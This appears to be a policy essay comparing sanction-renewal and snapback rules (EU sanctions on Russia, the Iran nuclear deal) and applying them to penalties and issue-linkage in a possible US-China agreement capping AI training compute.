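When a state breaks an agreement and will not return to it, the other parties usually respond with sanctions, such as export bans and asset freezes. Drafters have to decide what happens to those sanctions if nobody acts. They can make sanctions lapse on a fixed date unless the states imposing them agree to renew them, as the European Union has done with its sanctions on Russia since 2014. Or they can use snapback, under which lifted sanctions return unless the parties decide to keep them lifted. The UN Security Council included snapback in its 2015 resolution on Iran, and France, Germany and Britain used it in 2025.

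### The European Union's renewal votes

The EU's economic sanctions on Russia restrict trade, finance, energy and technology. Until 2026 they ran for six months at a time, ending on 31 January and 31 July, and every member government had to agree to each renewal. Travel bans and asset freezes on about 2,600 people and organisations have a separate six-month cycle, with dates in March and September, as Ukrinform's *EU extends sanctions against Russia for another six months* (2026) reported.

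The governments have renewed the economic sanctions more than twenty times without a lapse. But a government that held out could ask for something in return, as Hungary did under its prime minister, Viktor Orbán. In January 2025 he threatened to block the renewal due on the 31st because Ukraine had stopped carrying Russian gas through its pipelines at New Year. Hungary agreed on 27 January, after the European Commission, the EU's executive, promised to continue talks with Ukraine on gas supplies and to seek assurances about the oil pipeline that serves Hungary.

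The list of individuals came up for renewal seven weeks later, and Hungary wanted several names removed. On 14 March, the day before the deadline, the Council of the EU, where the governments vote, dropped four: the fertiliser billionaire Viatcheslav Moshe Kantor, the businessman Vladimir Rashevsky, the Russian sports minister Mikhail Degtyarev, and a sister of the billionaire Alisher Usmanov.

Removing four of about 2,400 names was a small concession for keeping the rest. The Council also removes people after losing cases in court, so not every deletion is a concession. It removed two more at the renewal in March 2026.

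Hungary won more when the EU needed its vote for new sanctions. In 2022 it secured an exemption for pipeline oil from the EU's ban on Russian crude and kept Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, off the sanctions list. In July 2025 Slovakia held up another package until the Commission gave it written assurances about the planned end of Russian gas imports. Neither case involved a renewal date, so the need for unanimity probably mattered more than the deadline. An end date still makes a veto more consequential, because blocking a renewal removes sanctions already in force, rather than only preventing new ones.

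Even a small chance of refusal adds up when so many governments must agree. If each of 27 members had a 1% chance of refusing at any given renewal, independently of the others, about 24% of renewals would fail. Far fewer have actually failed, presumably because governments that threaten to refuse mostly want concessions, and the others are able to grant them.

In June 2026 the EU's leaders extended the economic sanctions on Russia until 31 July 2027, according to the Council of the EU's *Russia’s war of aggression against Ukraine* (2026). This was the first twelve-month renewal, according to *EU verlängert Russland-Sanktionen erstmalig um zwölf Monate* (2026) in the Austrian newspaper Kurier. The longer interval halves the number of times a government can threaten to let the sanctions lapse, but any one government can still end them at the deadline.

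### Taking the frozen assets out of reach of a veto

The EU was less willing to run that risk with the Russian central bank's reserves. It had frozen about €210 billion of them in 2022, most of it at Euroclear, a Brussels company that holds securities for banks and governments. The freeze depended on the same six-monthly vote as the other economic sanctions. In late 2025 the members were discussing a loan to Ukraine backed by these assets and, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), feared that one veto would force the EU to return them to Russia.

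On 12 December 2025 the Council adopted a regulation under Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers economic emergencies and requires only a qualified majority. A qualified majority is 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Hungary and Slovakia voted against. NV's *EU tightens grip on frozen Russian assets, bypassing Hungary* (2025), citing Politico, described the decision as a setback for Russian hopes that a peace settlement would release the frozen assets.

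*Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) bans any transfer of the reserves and has no end date. The ban stops once Russia has ended the war, has paid Ukraine enough for reconstruction to proceed without economic harm to the EU, and no longer poses a serious risk to the EU's economy. The Council of the EU then has to amend the regulation on a proposal from the Commission. Before December, one government could have freed the reserves by refusing to renew the freeze, but now fifteen governments and the Commission have to act together to free them.

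A week later the EU's leaders decided to fund Ukraine by borrowing on the markets instead, but they kept the freeze. The Commission must complete its first review of the regulation by 31 December 2026 and review it again every year after that. The freeze does not lapse if a review is late or the governments disagree about it.

The change has a legal weakness. Financial sanctions normally rest on a foreign policy decision that EU members must make unanimously. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the freeze is still foreign policy and that adopting it by majority breaches the EU's treaties. Valentin Kreilinger of the Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies (*Article 122 TFEU*, 2025) called the change a risky legal workaround.

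The Russian central bank made a similar argument in March 2026, when it asked the EU's courts to annul the regulation. By October the court had allowed twelve member states, the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief to intervene on the Council's side (RIA Novosti's legal news service). The case is still open. If the bank wins, the EU would presumably have to rely again on the older freeze, which member states must renew unanimously. In September 2026 an EU court dismissed a separate Hungarian challenge to aid for Ukraine linked to the frozen assets (Euronews, *EU court dismisses Hungary's challenge to Russian asset aid*, 2026).

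Russia has also gone to its own courts, and one in Moscow ordered Euroclear to pay more than $250 billion in damages. The Moscow Times' *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court* (2026) cited Belgian reports that Euroclear had sued in Belgium to block the award. A Moscow appeal court upheld the award in July, a ruling that Teraz.sk's *Rusky súd zamietol odvolanie Euroclear v prípade zmrazených aktív* (2026) considered largely symbolic. The regulation forbids anyone in the EU to enforce such a ruling.

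### How sanctions on Iran could return

In July 2015 Iran reached a nuclear deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to 3–5%, and weapons use about 90%. Iran also agreed to keep no more than 202.8 kg of enriched uranium. In return, the other parties lifted sanctions, and Security Council Resolution 2231 ended the measures in six earlier resolutions.

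The American negotiators wanted to be able to restore those measures even if Russia or China objected. Under the usual rules, either could have vetoed a proposal to reimpose them. Resolution 2231 therefore has the Council vote on a proposal to keep the sanctions lifted, and they return if it fails.

A party that wanted to use this procedure first had to go through the deal's own dispute process. A commission of the parties had 15 days to resolve the complaint. Foreign ministers or an advisory board then had another 15 days, and the commission had five more to consider the board's opinion. After those 35 days, which the parties could extend by consensus, the complaining state could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance". Under the resolution, that notification started a 30-day period.

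| Day | What the resolution required | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A party to the deal notifies the Council | France, Germany and Britain did so on 28 August |
| 10 | If no member has proposed keeping the sanctions lifted, the Council's president must do so | South Korea, which held the presidency in September, submitted the text |
| By 30 | The Council votes | On 19 September four members voted in favour, nine against, and two abstained |
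| End of 30 | If no such resolution has passed, the old sanctions apply again from midnight GMT | They returned at 8 p.m. on 27 September in New York, which was already midnight in London's winter time |

In *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran’s nuclear programme*, a note on Security Council procedure, Sievers and Daws (2020) pointed out that the sanctions would return if the proposal got too few votes, even without a veto. That happened in 2025, when the proposal got four of the nine votes it needed, so Britain, France and the United States did not need their vetoes. Sievers and Daws also found a modest precedent in some of the Council's sanctions committees, which had occasionally adopted decisions automatically unless every member rejected them.

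### Iran's reductions and its 60-day deadlines

The deal had no withdrawal clause, but President Trump took the United States out of it on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions, including on Iran's oil. Iran kept to the deal's limits for a year. Then, on 8 May 2019, President Hassan Rouhani announced that Iran would stop observing two of them, and gave the remaining parties 60 days to protect its oil sales and banking. As each deadline passed, Iran stopped observing another limit.

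| Date | What Iran stopped observing |
|---|---|
| 8 May 2019 | The caps on its stocks of enriched uranium and heavy water |
| 7 July 2019 | The 3.67% limit on enrichment, which it raised to about 4.5% |
| 6 September 2019 | The limits on centrifuge research (centrifuges are the machines that enrich uranium) |
| 5 November 2019 | The ban on enriching at Fordow, an underground site |
| 5 January 2020 | The limit on the number of centrifuges |
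| 4 January 2021 | Enrichment rose to 20% |
| 23 February 2021 | The additional inspections that the deal had introduced |
| April 2021 | Enrichment rose to 60% |

The first five steps came about 60 days apart. Iran chose steps it could reverse fairly easily, at least on paper, and promised to return to the limits if it received the deal's economic benefits. It also argued that the text allowed these steps, because a party could stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part" if a serious complaint went unresolved.

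The deadlines did not get Iran the oil revenue it wanted. The European governments set up a payment channel for trade with Iran, but it handled very little, and France proposed a $15 billion credit line that depended on American consent. European companies avoided Iran because they feared losing access to the American market. Iran was pressing governments that wanted to save the deal but could not deliver the revenue, while the United States, which could, had already left the deal.

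Iran's schedule of steps started as bargaining but became a way of retaliating. In late 2020 its parliament ordered uranium enrichment raised to 20% and inspections cut after the killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a senior nuclear scientist. The rise to 60% came days after sabotage at the Natanz enrichment plant. Each step was also harder to undo than the last, because technicians who have learned to run advanced centrifuges keep that knowledge.

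France, Germany and Britain started the dispute process on 14 January 2020, nine days after the fifth step. The parties then extended the time limit without setting a new date. The Europeans wanted to preserve the deal, and Iran's foreign minister had warned that Iran would leave the NPT if they took the matter to the Security Council.

The United States tried to use the procedure in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. In a letter published by the United Nations (2020), it argued that it had withdrawn only from a non-binding political arrangement and kept its rights under the resolution. Nearly all the Council's members disagreed, and the Council took no action. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Program and U.N. Sanctions Reimposition* (2025) still described the question as open to debate, since the resolution does not mention what happens to a party that stops meeting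 its commitments. A sentence in the resolution stating whether such a party could still use the procedure would have settled the question.

### The European trigger in 2025

The snapback procedure was due to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect. Because the procedure took 30 days, the Europeans had to give notice by mid-September or lose the option. By then Iran had just under ten tonnes of enriched uranium, nearly 50 times the agreed limit. On 12 June the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day, the United States bombed three nuclear sites, and in July Iran suspended co-operation with the inspectors.

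The three governments offered to postpone the deadline if Iran let the inspectors back, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. They gave notice on 28 August. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA agreed on an arrangement to restart inspections, but the Europeans considered it insufficient. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed on 26 September, and the sanctions returned the next day. The EU restored its own measures on 29 September.

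So a deadline that the drafters included to reassure Iran forced a decision at a very bad time, two months after a war. Without the deadline, the Europeans could have given the September arrangement some months to work. They could also have waited indefinitely, as they had since 2020, while Iran enriched more uranium.

Russia and China rejected the result. In August Russia had argued that the parties never completed the dispute process begun in 2020, and that governments that had failed to meet their own commitments could not invoke the procedure. (The United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) summarises the letters.) In September Russia, China and Iran jointly urged the Council to treat the European notice as "null and void". On 18 October they declared that Resolution 2231 had expired and that the Security Council's consideration of the issue had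 ended. France, Germany and Britain answered in November that they had followed the procedure exactly.

The UN secretariat told member states that the sanctions applied again, and a later UN briefing to the Council repeated this. But sanctions also need people to administer them. Sievers and Daws noted in 2020 that the resolution did not say whether the old sanctions committee would return, though they presumed it would. Russia argued in September 2025 that there was no basis for re-establishing it. The restored sanctions are therefore binding law for some of the world's largest economies, while Russia and China say the sanctions do not exist.

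### Iran's inspections after the sanctions returned

Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, announced on 26 September 2025 that Iran would stay in the NPT but suspend the arrangement it had just made with IAEA inspectors (*Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, Arms Control Today, 2025). By 19 November, inspectors had nonetheless returned to many of the sites that the June attacks had missed (IAEA, 2025).

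The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. In June the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, expected a US-Iranian memorandum to let inspectors back into the enrichment plants (Pandey 2026, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*). But in September the United States and the three European governments told the agency's board that inspectors had entered no declared nuclear site since June. They added that Iran had not disclosed even the precise location of a fourth enrichment plant at Isfahan (UK government 2026, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*).

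The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's uranium enriched to 60% was 440.9 kg (EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026)). By the agency's usual yardstick, that is enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The figure dates from 13 June 2025, and the agency cannot establish where the material is now. Iran considers routine inspections "materially impracticable" while it is under attack (Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026)). The four Western governments accept that safety concerns have affected the IAEA's work, but they cite its view that no technical or safety reason now keeps inspectors out.

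On 9 September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The agency's statute had required this step since the finding of June 2025, but the board had postponed it to give Iran more time (another statement published by the UK government, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called new penalties unlikely because Russia and China can veto them. At a Security Council meeting on 27 October, Grossi again asked Iran for access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In November Iranian members of parliament debated leaving the NPT (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026). On 23 November the head of a parliamentary committee told RIA Novosti that several bills were ready and awaited a decision by the leadership.

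Snapback was not the main cause of this collapse in inspections. Iran had already suspended co-operation after the June bombing, and a second war followed. The return of sanctions ended the September arrangement. It probably also strengthened the Iranians who wanted to leave the treaty, but Iran was still a member fourteen months later.

### Comparing the two defaults

Both rules give unusual power to a single government. Under the EU's renewals, one member can threaten to end the sanctions, and may use that threat in a dispute that has little to do with Russia. Under Resolution 2231, one party could restore the sanctions even if all the others objected. The renewal rule therefore favors a target with friends among the states imposing the sanctions, while snapback favors a party that suspects a violation.

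Snapback can also make agreement easier. A government is more willing to lift sanctions if it can restore them, and Russia and China accepted the procedure in 2015 for the sake of a deal. But companies are reluctant to invest in a country when sanctions on it could return after 65 days. Resolution 2231 offered some protection for contracts signed before sanctions returned, though this did little to reassure investors, who worried more about American sanctions.

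Automatic return also binds the accuser's allies. UN sanctions are compulsory for all member states, so countries that would have preferred more diplomacy had to apply them without getting a vote. The accuser does not need a long campaign to gather support, but governments that never accepted the decision will enforce it half-heartedly or not at all.

The worst feature of the Iran procedure was that the Europeans could use it only once, and only at full strength. Suppose each small violation does the other parties 3 units of harm and gains the violator 2, while restoring every sanction would do those parties 10 units of harm, because the agreement might collapse. If they expect each violation to be the last, they never respond, and after five violations they have suffered 15. A small penalty that harmed them by 1 and the violator by 3 would have been worth imposing after the first violation,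 and would have left the violator worse off than if it had complied. Iran took its steps over two years, and the Security Council imposed no penalty of that kind.

Once the Europeans had used snapback, they also had little left to offer. Only a new resolution can lift the restored sanctions, and Britain, France and the United States can each veto it. A government that doubts it will ever get relief has less reason to comply. The EU's freeze on Russia's reserves has a similar weakness, because Russia would have to meet three demanding conditions and then wait for at least fifteen governments to agree that it had met them.

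### Penalties in an AI agreement

The likely penalties for breaking a compute agreement are restrictions on the goods it covers. Members could stop delivering AI chips, refuse to service chip-making machines, or block access to data centres abroad. These measures need the help of the countries that make the equipment, so the rule for imposing them must bind those countries as well as the two main rivals.

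A vote to impose or renew penalties would probably fail whenever the accused was the United States or China, since each has friendly governments that could withhold consent. It would be better if penalties followed automatically from a finding by the inspectors, unless a large majority voted to stop them, with neither the accused nor the accuser voting. The World Trade Organization has used a stronger version of this rule since 1995, in which trade rulings take effect unless every member, including the winner, rejects them. But the United States blocked the appointment of appeal judges, and since December 2019 a losing government has been able to stall a ruling by appealing to a body with too few judges to hear the case. Automatic rules still need people in office to apply them, so an AI agreement should let inspectors and panel members stay until they are replaced.

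Washington and Beijing may well refuse to let other governments' votes decide their penalties. A weaker alternative would let either of them start penalties alone, but only after inspectors had confirmed a breach, so that neither could act on its own accusation. A party that has left the agreement or is in confirmed breach should lose the right to start penalties, which would avoid disputes like the ones over the American claim of 2020 and the Russian objection of 2025.

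The evidence required should rise with the severity of the penalty. Suppose that a state breaks the cap in 2% of quarters, and that monitoring raises an alarm in 90% of those quarters and a false alarm in 5% of the others. Then only about 27% of alarms are genuine, so imposing full sanctions after an alarm alone would punish an innocent state nearly three times out of four. If inspectors then visited and also found a violation, the probability that it was real would rise to about 87%, assuming that inspections were as accurate as monitoring and that their errors were independent. Members could reasonably demand access after an alarm, and impose serious penalties only if the visit confirmed a violation or the state refused to allow one.

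| What the inspectors report | What follows automatically | Can the members stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| An unexplained alarm at a data centre | Inspectors may visit within 48 hours, and chip deliveries to that site pause | No |
| The state refuses the visit | All chip deliveries to the state stop, and it loses its vote on the cap | Yes, by three-quarters within ten days |
| A confirmed run above the cap | Members also stop servicing its chip-making machines and close their data centres to its companies | Yes, by three-quarters within ten days |
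| The state has not returned to compliance 30 days later | Each other member may train models up to the level of the forbidden one | Yes, by three-quarters within ten days |

The penalties should start before the members vote. Under the Iran nuclear deal, the dispute process and the Security Council's waiting period together took at least 65 days, whereas a state with 500,000 chips could finish a training run ten times the size of the cap in 23 days. Even an immediate penalty would not stop a run in progress, because the state already has the chips. It could only make the next run harder and reduce the profit from the current one, and it would have less effect on a state that makes its own chips.

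That weakness is a reason to include the measure in the last row, which hurts the violator by removing its lead. Matching also loosens the cap for everyone, so members should treat it as a last resort, and the agreement could limit the matching right to the size of the confirmed run.

A penalty could stay in force until inspectors certify that the state is complying again, and then end without a vote. It should not expire after six months, since a violator could wait it out, and it should not need a unanimous vote to continue. If the state broke the rules again, the same penalties would return on the next finding of a violation. Members could use this mechanism as often as they needed for as long as the cap was in force.

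## Deciding what other disputes the agreement is tied to

Cutting off chips as a penalty ties a compute cap to the chip trade, which the agreement would itself cover. Governments can also make their compliance with an agreement depend on an unrelated dispute, which is called *linkage*. Russia did this when it made its return to New START depend on American policy in Ukraine. Under the opposite policy, *compartmentalisation*, the parties keep carrying out and discussing an agreement whatever else they are quarrelling about.

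Diplomats also use "linkage" to mean bargaining over several subjects at once, before anyone signs. The case for linkage is easiest to make at that stage.

### What governments gain by linking issues

Suppose a compute cap would make one state better off by 5 and its rival worse off by 2, so the rival refuses it. Looser limits on chip exports would make the rival better off by 4 and the first state worse off by 3, so the first state refuses those. If the two states adopt both measures together, each gains 2.

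Linkage can also help to enforce a deal. Suppose a state would gain 6 by cheating on the cap and lose 5 when the cap then collapsed, so it would cheat. But suppose it also has a trade agreement with the same partner, where it would gain 1 by cheating and lose 4 if the agreement collapsed. If the partner would end both agreements in response to cheating on either, the state would lose 9 by cheating. Even cheating on both would gain it only 7, so it complies with both. This works only if the state believes its partner would really give up the trade agreement, which would hurt the partner too.

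### What linkage costs

The obvious objection is that any quarrel can then halt the agreement. Suppose an AI agreement has a 5% chance each year of failing for reasons of its own. It has a 77% chance of lasting five years. If the parties tie it to three other disputes, say over Taiwan, tariffs and rare earths, and each dispute has a one-in-ten chance each year of a rupture bad enough to halt the agreement, the chance of lasting five years falls to 16%. Even if linkage deterred all cheating and removed the original 5% risk, the figure would be only 21%. (This treats the disputes as independent. Quarrels between rivals tend to come in clusters, so the true figure would probably be somewhat higher.)

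Linkage can also win only concessions that the other side would rather make than lose the agreement. If a state would lose 12 by giving way over Taiwan and 10 if the AI agreement collapsed, its critical risk is above 100%, so it should hold firm even if the agreement is certain to collapse.

### Russia, China and the end of separate arms control

For decades, American officials and their Soviet, later Russian, counterparts negotiated over nuclear weapons separately from other disputes, arguing that such weapons were uniquely destructive. The Federation of American Scientists judges that this largely worked, although the separation was never complete. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the US Senate did not ratify SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. Both governments still said they would observe its limits, and the United States did so until 1986.

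Russia has since openly rejected the approach. In 2023 Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, told the news agency TASS that Moscow could not discuss arms control in isolation, because the United States chose the issues that interested it and excluded equally important Russian ones. On 3 February 2026, two days before New START lapsed, he said that talks on nuclear stability would need "far-reaching shifts" in overall American policy towards Russia.

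Ryabkov's complaint has some merit, because compartmentalisation favours the side that chooses which subject to separate from other disputes. But Russia compartmentalised more in practice than his words suggested. It withheld the inspections and data that the United States wanted, while keeping to the duties that also protected Russia.

China has also tied arms control to other disputes. In November 2023 Chinese and American officials held their first talks on nuclear arms control in several years. China halted the talks in July 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan and new trade restrictions, and a foreign ministry spokesman said the United States had to respect China's "core interests" before they could resume. That October the American government approved about $2 billion of further arms for Taiwan. China lost very little by halting the talks, since it had no limits to give up, but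 the halt did not change American policy. Even with the talks halted, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

China had used the tactic on a larger scale in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. It cancelled or suspended eight kinds of contact with the United States, including talks on climate change and meetings between military commanders. The climate talks resumed about three months later, but regular military contacts, which the two countries would have needed most in a crisis over Taiwan, took more than a year to recover.

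The United States has also treated Taiwan as something to bargain with. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, quoted President Trump as saying that arms sales to the island could be "a very good negotiating chip". In September a White House review was still holding up an arms package worth more than $14 billion.

### The Geneva meeting of 2024

The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024, six months after the two governments agreed to hold them. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) called the results modest. The two sides never met again in that format.

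The White House and the State Department sent specialists in technology to discuss extreme risks. China's delegation came mainly from the foreign ministry and, according to Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), wanted the United States to lift its export controls on chips. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that China saw the meeting as one pillar of a steadier relationship, much like the earlier climate talks, whereas the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. If that is right, China had linked the talks to other issues before they began.

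Nothing may have followed for a more mundane reason. The channel did not continue after the American administration changed in January 2025, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to how the governments had staffed it. Both explanations could be true. One meeting is very little evidence, and nobody can say whether the Chinese delegation would have stayed interested if chips had been off the agenda from the beginning.

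### What the two countries agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi took up AI again in Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the two governments would hold talks on it (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, spoke of a protocol on best practices to keep advanced models away from non-state groups. The leaders signed nothing on AI (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026).

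On 20 September Bessent and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. The Americans proposed that each country warn the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Bessent presented this as a means of communication, not a treaty, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), and Greer said that controls on chips and chip-making equipment were not part of the discussion. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the teams "also held" the AI talks during trade consultations. Although the officials left chips out, the same people discussed AI and tariffs in the same building on the same day.

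Xi visited the White House that week, and both governments then published statements announcing a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both. The texts are nearly identical, but the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and promises the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese one says "in" November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

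Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) notes that the American fact sheet does not define an incident. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The understandings Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on 19 November are vaguer still. Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" and that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed on human control of military AI, but his descriptions of this, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve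 humans, Bessent says* (2026), don't match. He said at one point that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and at another that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target in a minor skirmish would violate the first version but not the second.

| Date and place | What the leaders agreed | Where it is recorded | What they left open |
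|---|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | A dialogue between governments on AI | Statements by officials on both sides | Agenda, participants and date |
| September, Washington | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for AI incidents | A written text from each government | What counts as an incident, who answers, what follows an alert |
| November, Shenzhen | Minimum guardrails | Trump's television interview | What the guardrails are |
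| November, Shenzhen | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's television interview | Which decisions, and how either side would check |

In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs and the trade truce will also take up their time.

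Throughout this period the American government rejected international rules for AI. After the September summit Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue could not be allowed to "drift toward global governance". Trump argued that slowing AI development would help China catch up (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hold back innovation, and Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, 2026, *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation*). A limit on training compute therefore goes well beyond anything the two leaders have discussed in public.

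### Should chips be part of the bargain?

Most American specialists who favour the talks want to keep export controls out of them. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander (2026) take the strictest view, arguing in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the dialogue should not be a negotiation. Each government would explain how it tests models and reduces risks, and neither would make its own precautions depend on the other's. They cite the Lima understanding as a model, because each government already wanted humans to control nuclear weapons for its own reasons.

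Others who would exclude chips want the talks to achieve more. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes for safety agreements that would constrain China's AI development somewhat and America's modestly. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, suggests the governments define red lines on issues such as AI-enabled cyber attacks and stolen models. Singer rejects any "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States would ease export controls in return for Chinese safety measures.

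The opposing view is that chips are the main thing either side can offer or withhold. China has consistently acted on this view. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) concluded that Beijing wanted to head off new tariffs and export controls, and Stanciuc describes the chip controls as the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should accept limits on AI from a country that is already limiting China's AI through chip controls.

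So far the evidence favours keeping chips out, at least for modest agreements. The delegations in Geneva disagreed about whether chips were on the agenda, and the talks made no progress. In September 2026 Greer excluded chips, and within a week the governments announced the incident channel. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and the leaders still reached their understandings on AI. But a country gives up little by agreeing to receive warnings, so these cases don't show whether keeping chips out would also work for a cap that would stop a company from training its best model.

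A deal on a cap would need to include chip deliveries for two reasons. The state that is behind will want something in return for accepting a limit. And the penalties suggested earlier depend on stopping chip deliveries, so they would have little force against a state that was receiving none. MacCarthy and Schonander can leave chips out because they ask the parties for nothing that requires compensation or enforcement.

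How much China would concede in return for American chips is uncertain. Bessent said in November that the most advanced chip China could purchase under licence was Nvidia's H200, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while China built up its own industry. China may value better chips more highly. But any American offer of chips will be worth less as Chinese manufacturers improve, although Bessent thinks they are many years behind.

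Chips are also an awkward incentive, because the buyer keeps them if the agreement fails. Suppose the United States promised 500,000 chips of the kind assumed earlier. If it delivered them all at once, China could use them to finish a training run ten times the size of the cap in 23 days. If it delivered 25,000 each quarter and China left after the first delivery, the same run would take about 463 days on those chips alone. If China left after a year of deliveries, the run would take 116 days, so instalments help a good deal at first and much less later.

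Renting is safer than selling, since the owner of a data centre can end a customer's access the same day. The November rule on remote access works through licences, so the United States could allow renting as part of an agreement. China would dislike depending on foreign machines whose owners might learn about its work.

Two other subjects could easily end up in the same bargain. China may want access to the strongest American models. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, a model that had found many unknown software flaws. The United States may want China to restrict its open models, which anyone can download and modify. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep both subjects out of the talks, and warn that Beijing would see pressure over open models as a disguised attempt to hold back Chinese AI. That seems right for an exchange on safety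 testing. But under a compute cap, the parties would at least have to decide whether either side may openly release a model trained under the agreement.

### Keeping the agreement apart from other quarrels

These cases suggest linking issues while negotiating an agreement and separating them once it is in force. The parties can trade chips for a cap and write both commitments into the text. After that, a party's performance should depend only on what the text covers. The agreement could include a clause that rules out suspension over outside events and lists the related matters, such as chip deliveries, that could justify it.

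Negotiators need to take the same care with the preamble, because Russia based part of its legal case for suspending New START on the preamble's references to trust and co-operation. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, both governments endorsed "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". China's foreign minister said the phrase included respect for China's core interests, and Xi called Taiwan the most important issue between the countries (Liu 2026, *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*). The White House fact sheet did not mention Taiwan. If negotiators copied the phrase into the preamble of an AI agreement, China could later argue that an arms sale to Taiwan had undermined the basis of the agreement.

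*Separate channels* are probably the most useful device. The 1988 agreement on missile launches survived the suspension of New START partly because it was a separate agreement and both sides wanted to avoid mistaking a test for an attack. An incident channel for AI has a similar purpose. In an example from Lawfare, an American autonomous system malfunctions in the South China Sea, and the United States wants to tell China quickly that it did not intend the system's actions.

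logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* argues that the existing Beijing-Washington hotline and the link between the defence ministries fall short in speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. Resilience is the hardest to supply, as China's cancellations in 2022 showed. The parties could put the AI channel in a short agreement of its own, so that suspending the cap would not suspend the warnings. They could also staff it with technical officers on permanent duty who do not report to the trade negotiators. Bessent currently leads for the United States on both AI and tariffs, so he can easily trade one for the other, and a breakdown over tariffs would involve the same people who negotiate on AI.

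The channel also needs a definition of an incident, or each government can decide after the event that nothing reportable happened. The definition could sensibly start with theft of a leading model's weights and loss of control over a system connected to power or banking networks. The parties should require a first warning within hours and let the explanation follow later.

*Separate dates* make it harder to turn a trade deadline into an AI deadline. The trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, and the meeting in Miami a few weeks earlier will be the obvious place to settle everything at once. China's foreign ministry describes the relationship as "anchored by presidential engagement", so a cancelled summit could stall talks on every subject. Negotiators could keep the annual revision of a cap at least two months away from any trade deadline and have officials decide it, involving the presidents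 only if the officials fail. The drawback is that neither side could then offer a concession on tariffs to break a deadlock over the cap.

The agreement should require *technical contacts* to continue when political talks stop. Officials could test the incident channel every week and hold an expert meeting every 60 days, on dates fixed a year ahead so that neither government has to issue an invitation. If one side cancels, the meeting would move automatically to a date within 14 days. The Geneva channel did not outlast an election, so the agreement should assign these duties to permanent posts.

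The experts would have enough to discuss. Singer proposes that they compare ways of organising "red teams", groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave, but not the prompts that extract dangerous information. He notes that Shanghai AI Lab has run its own tests for extreme risks, and that an Anthropic co-founder called the results similar to his company's.

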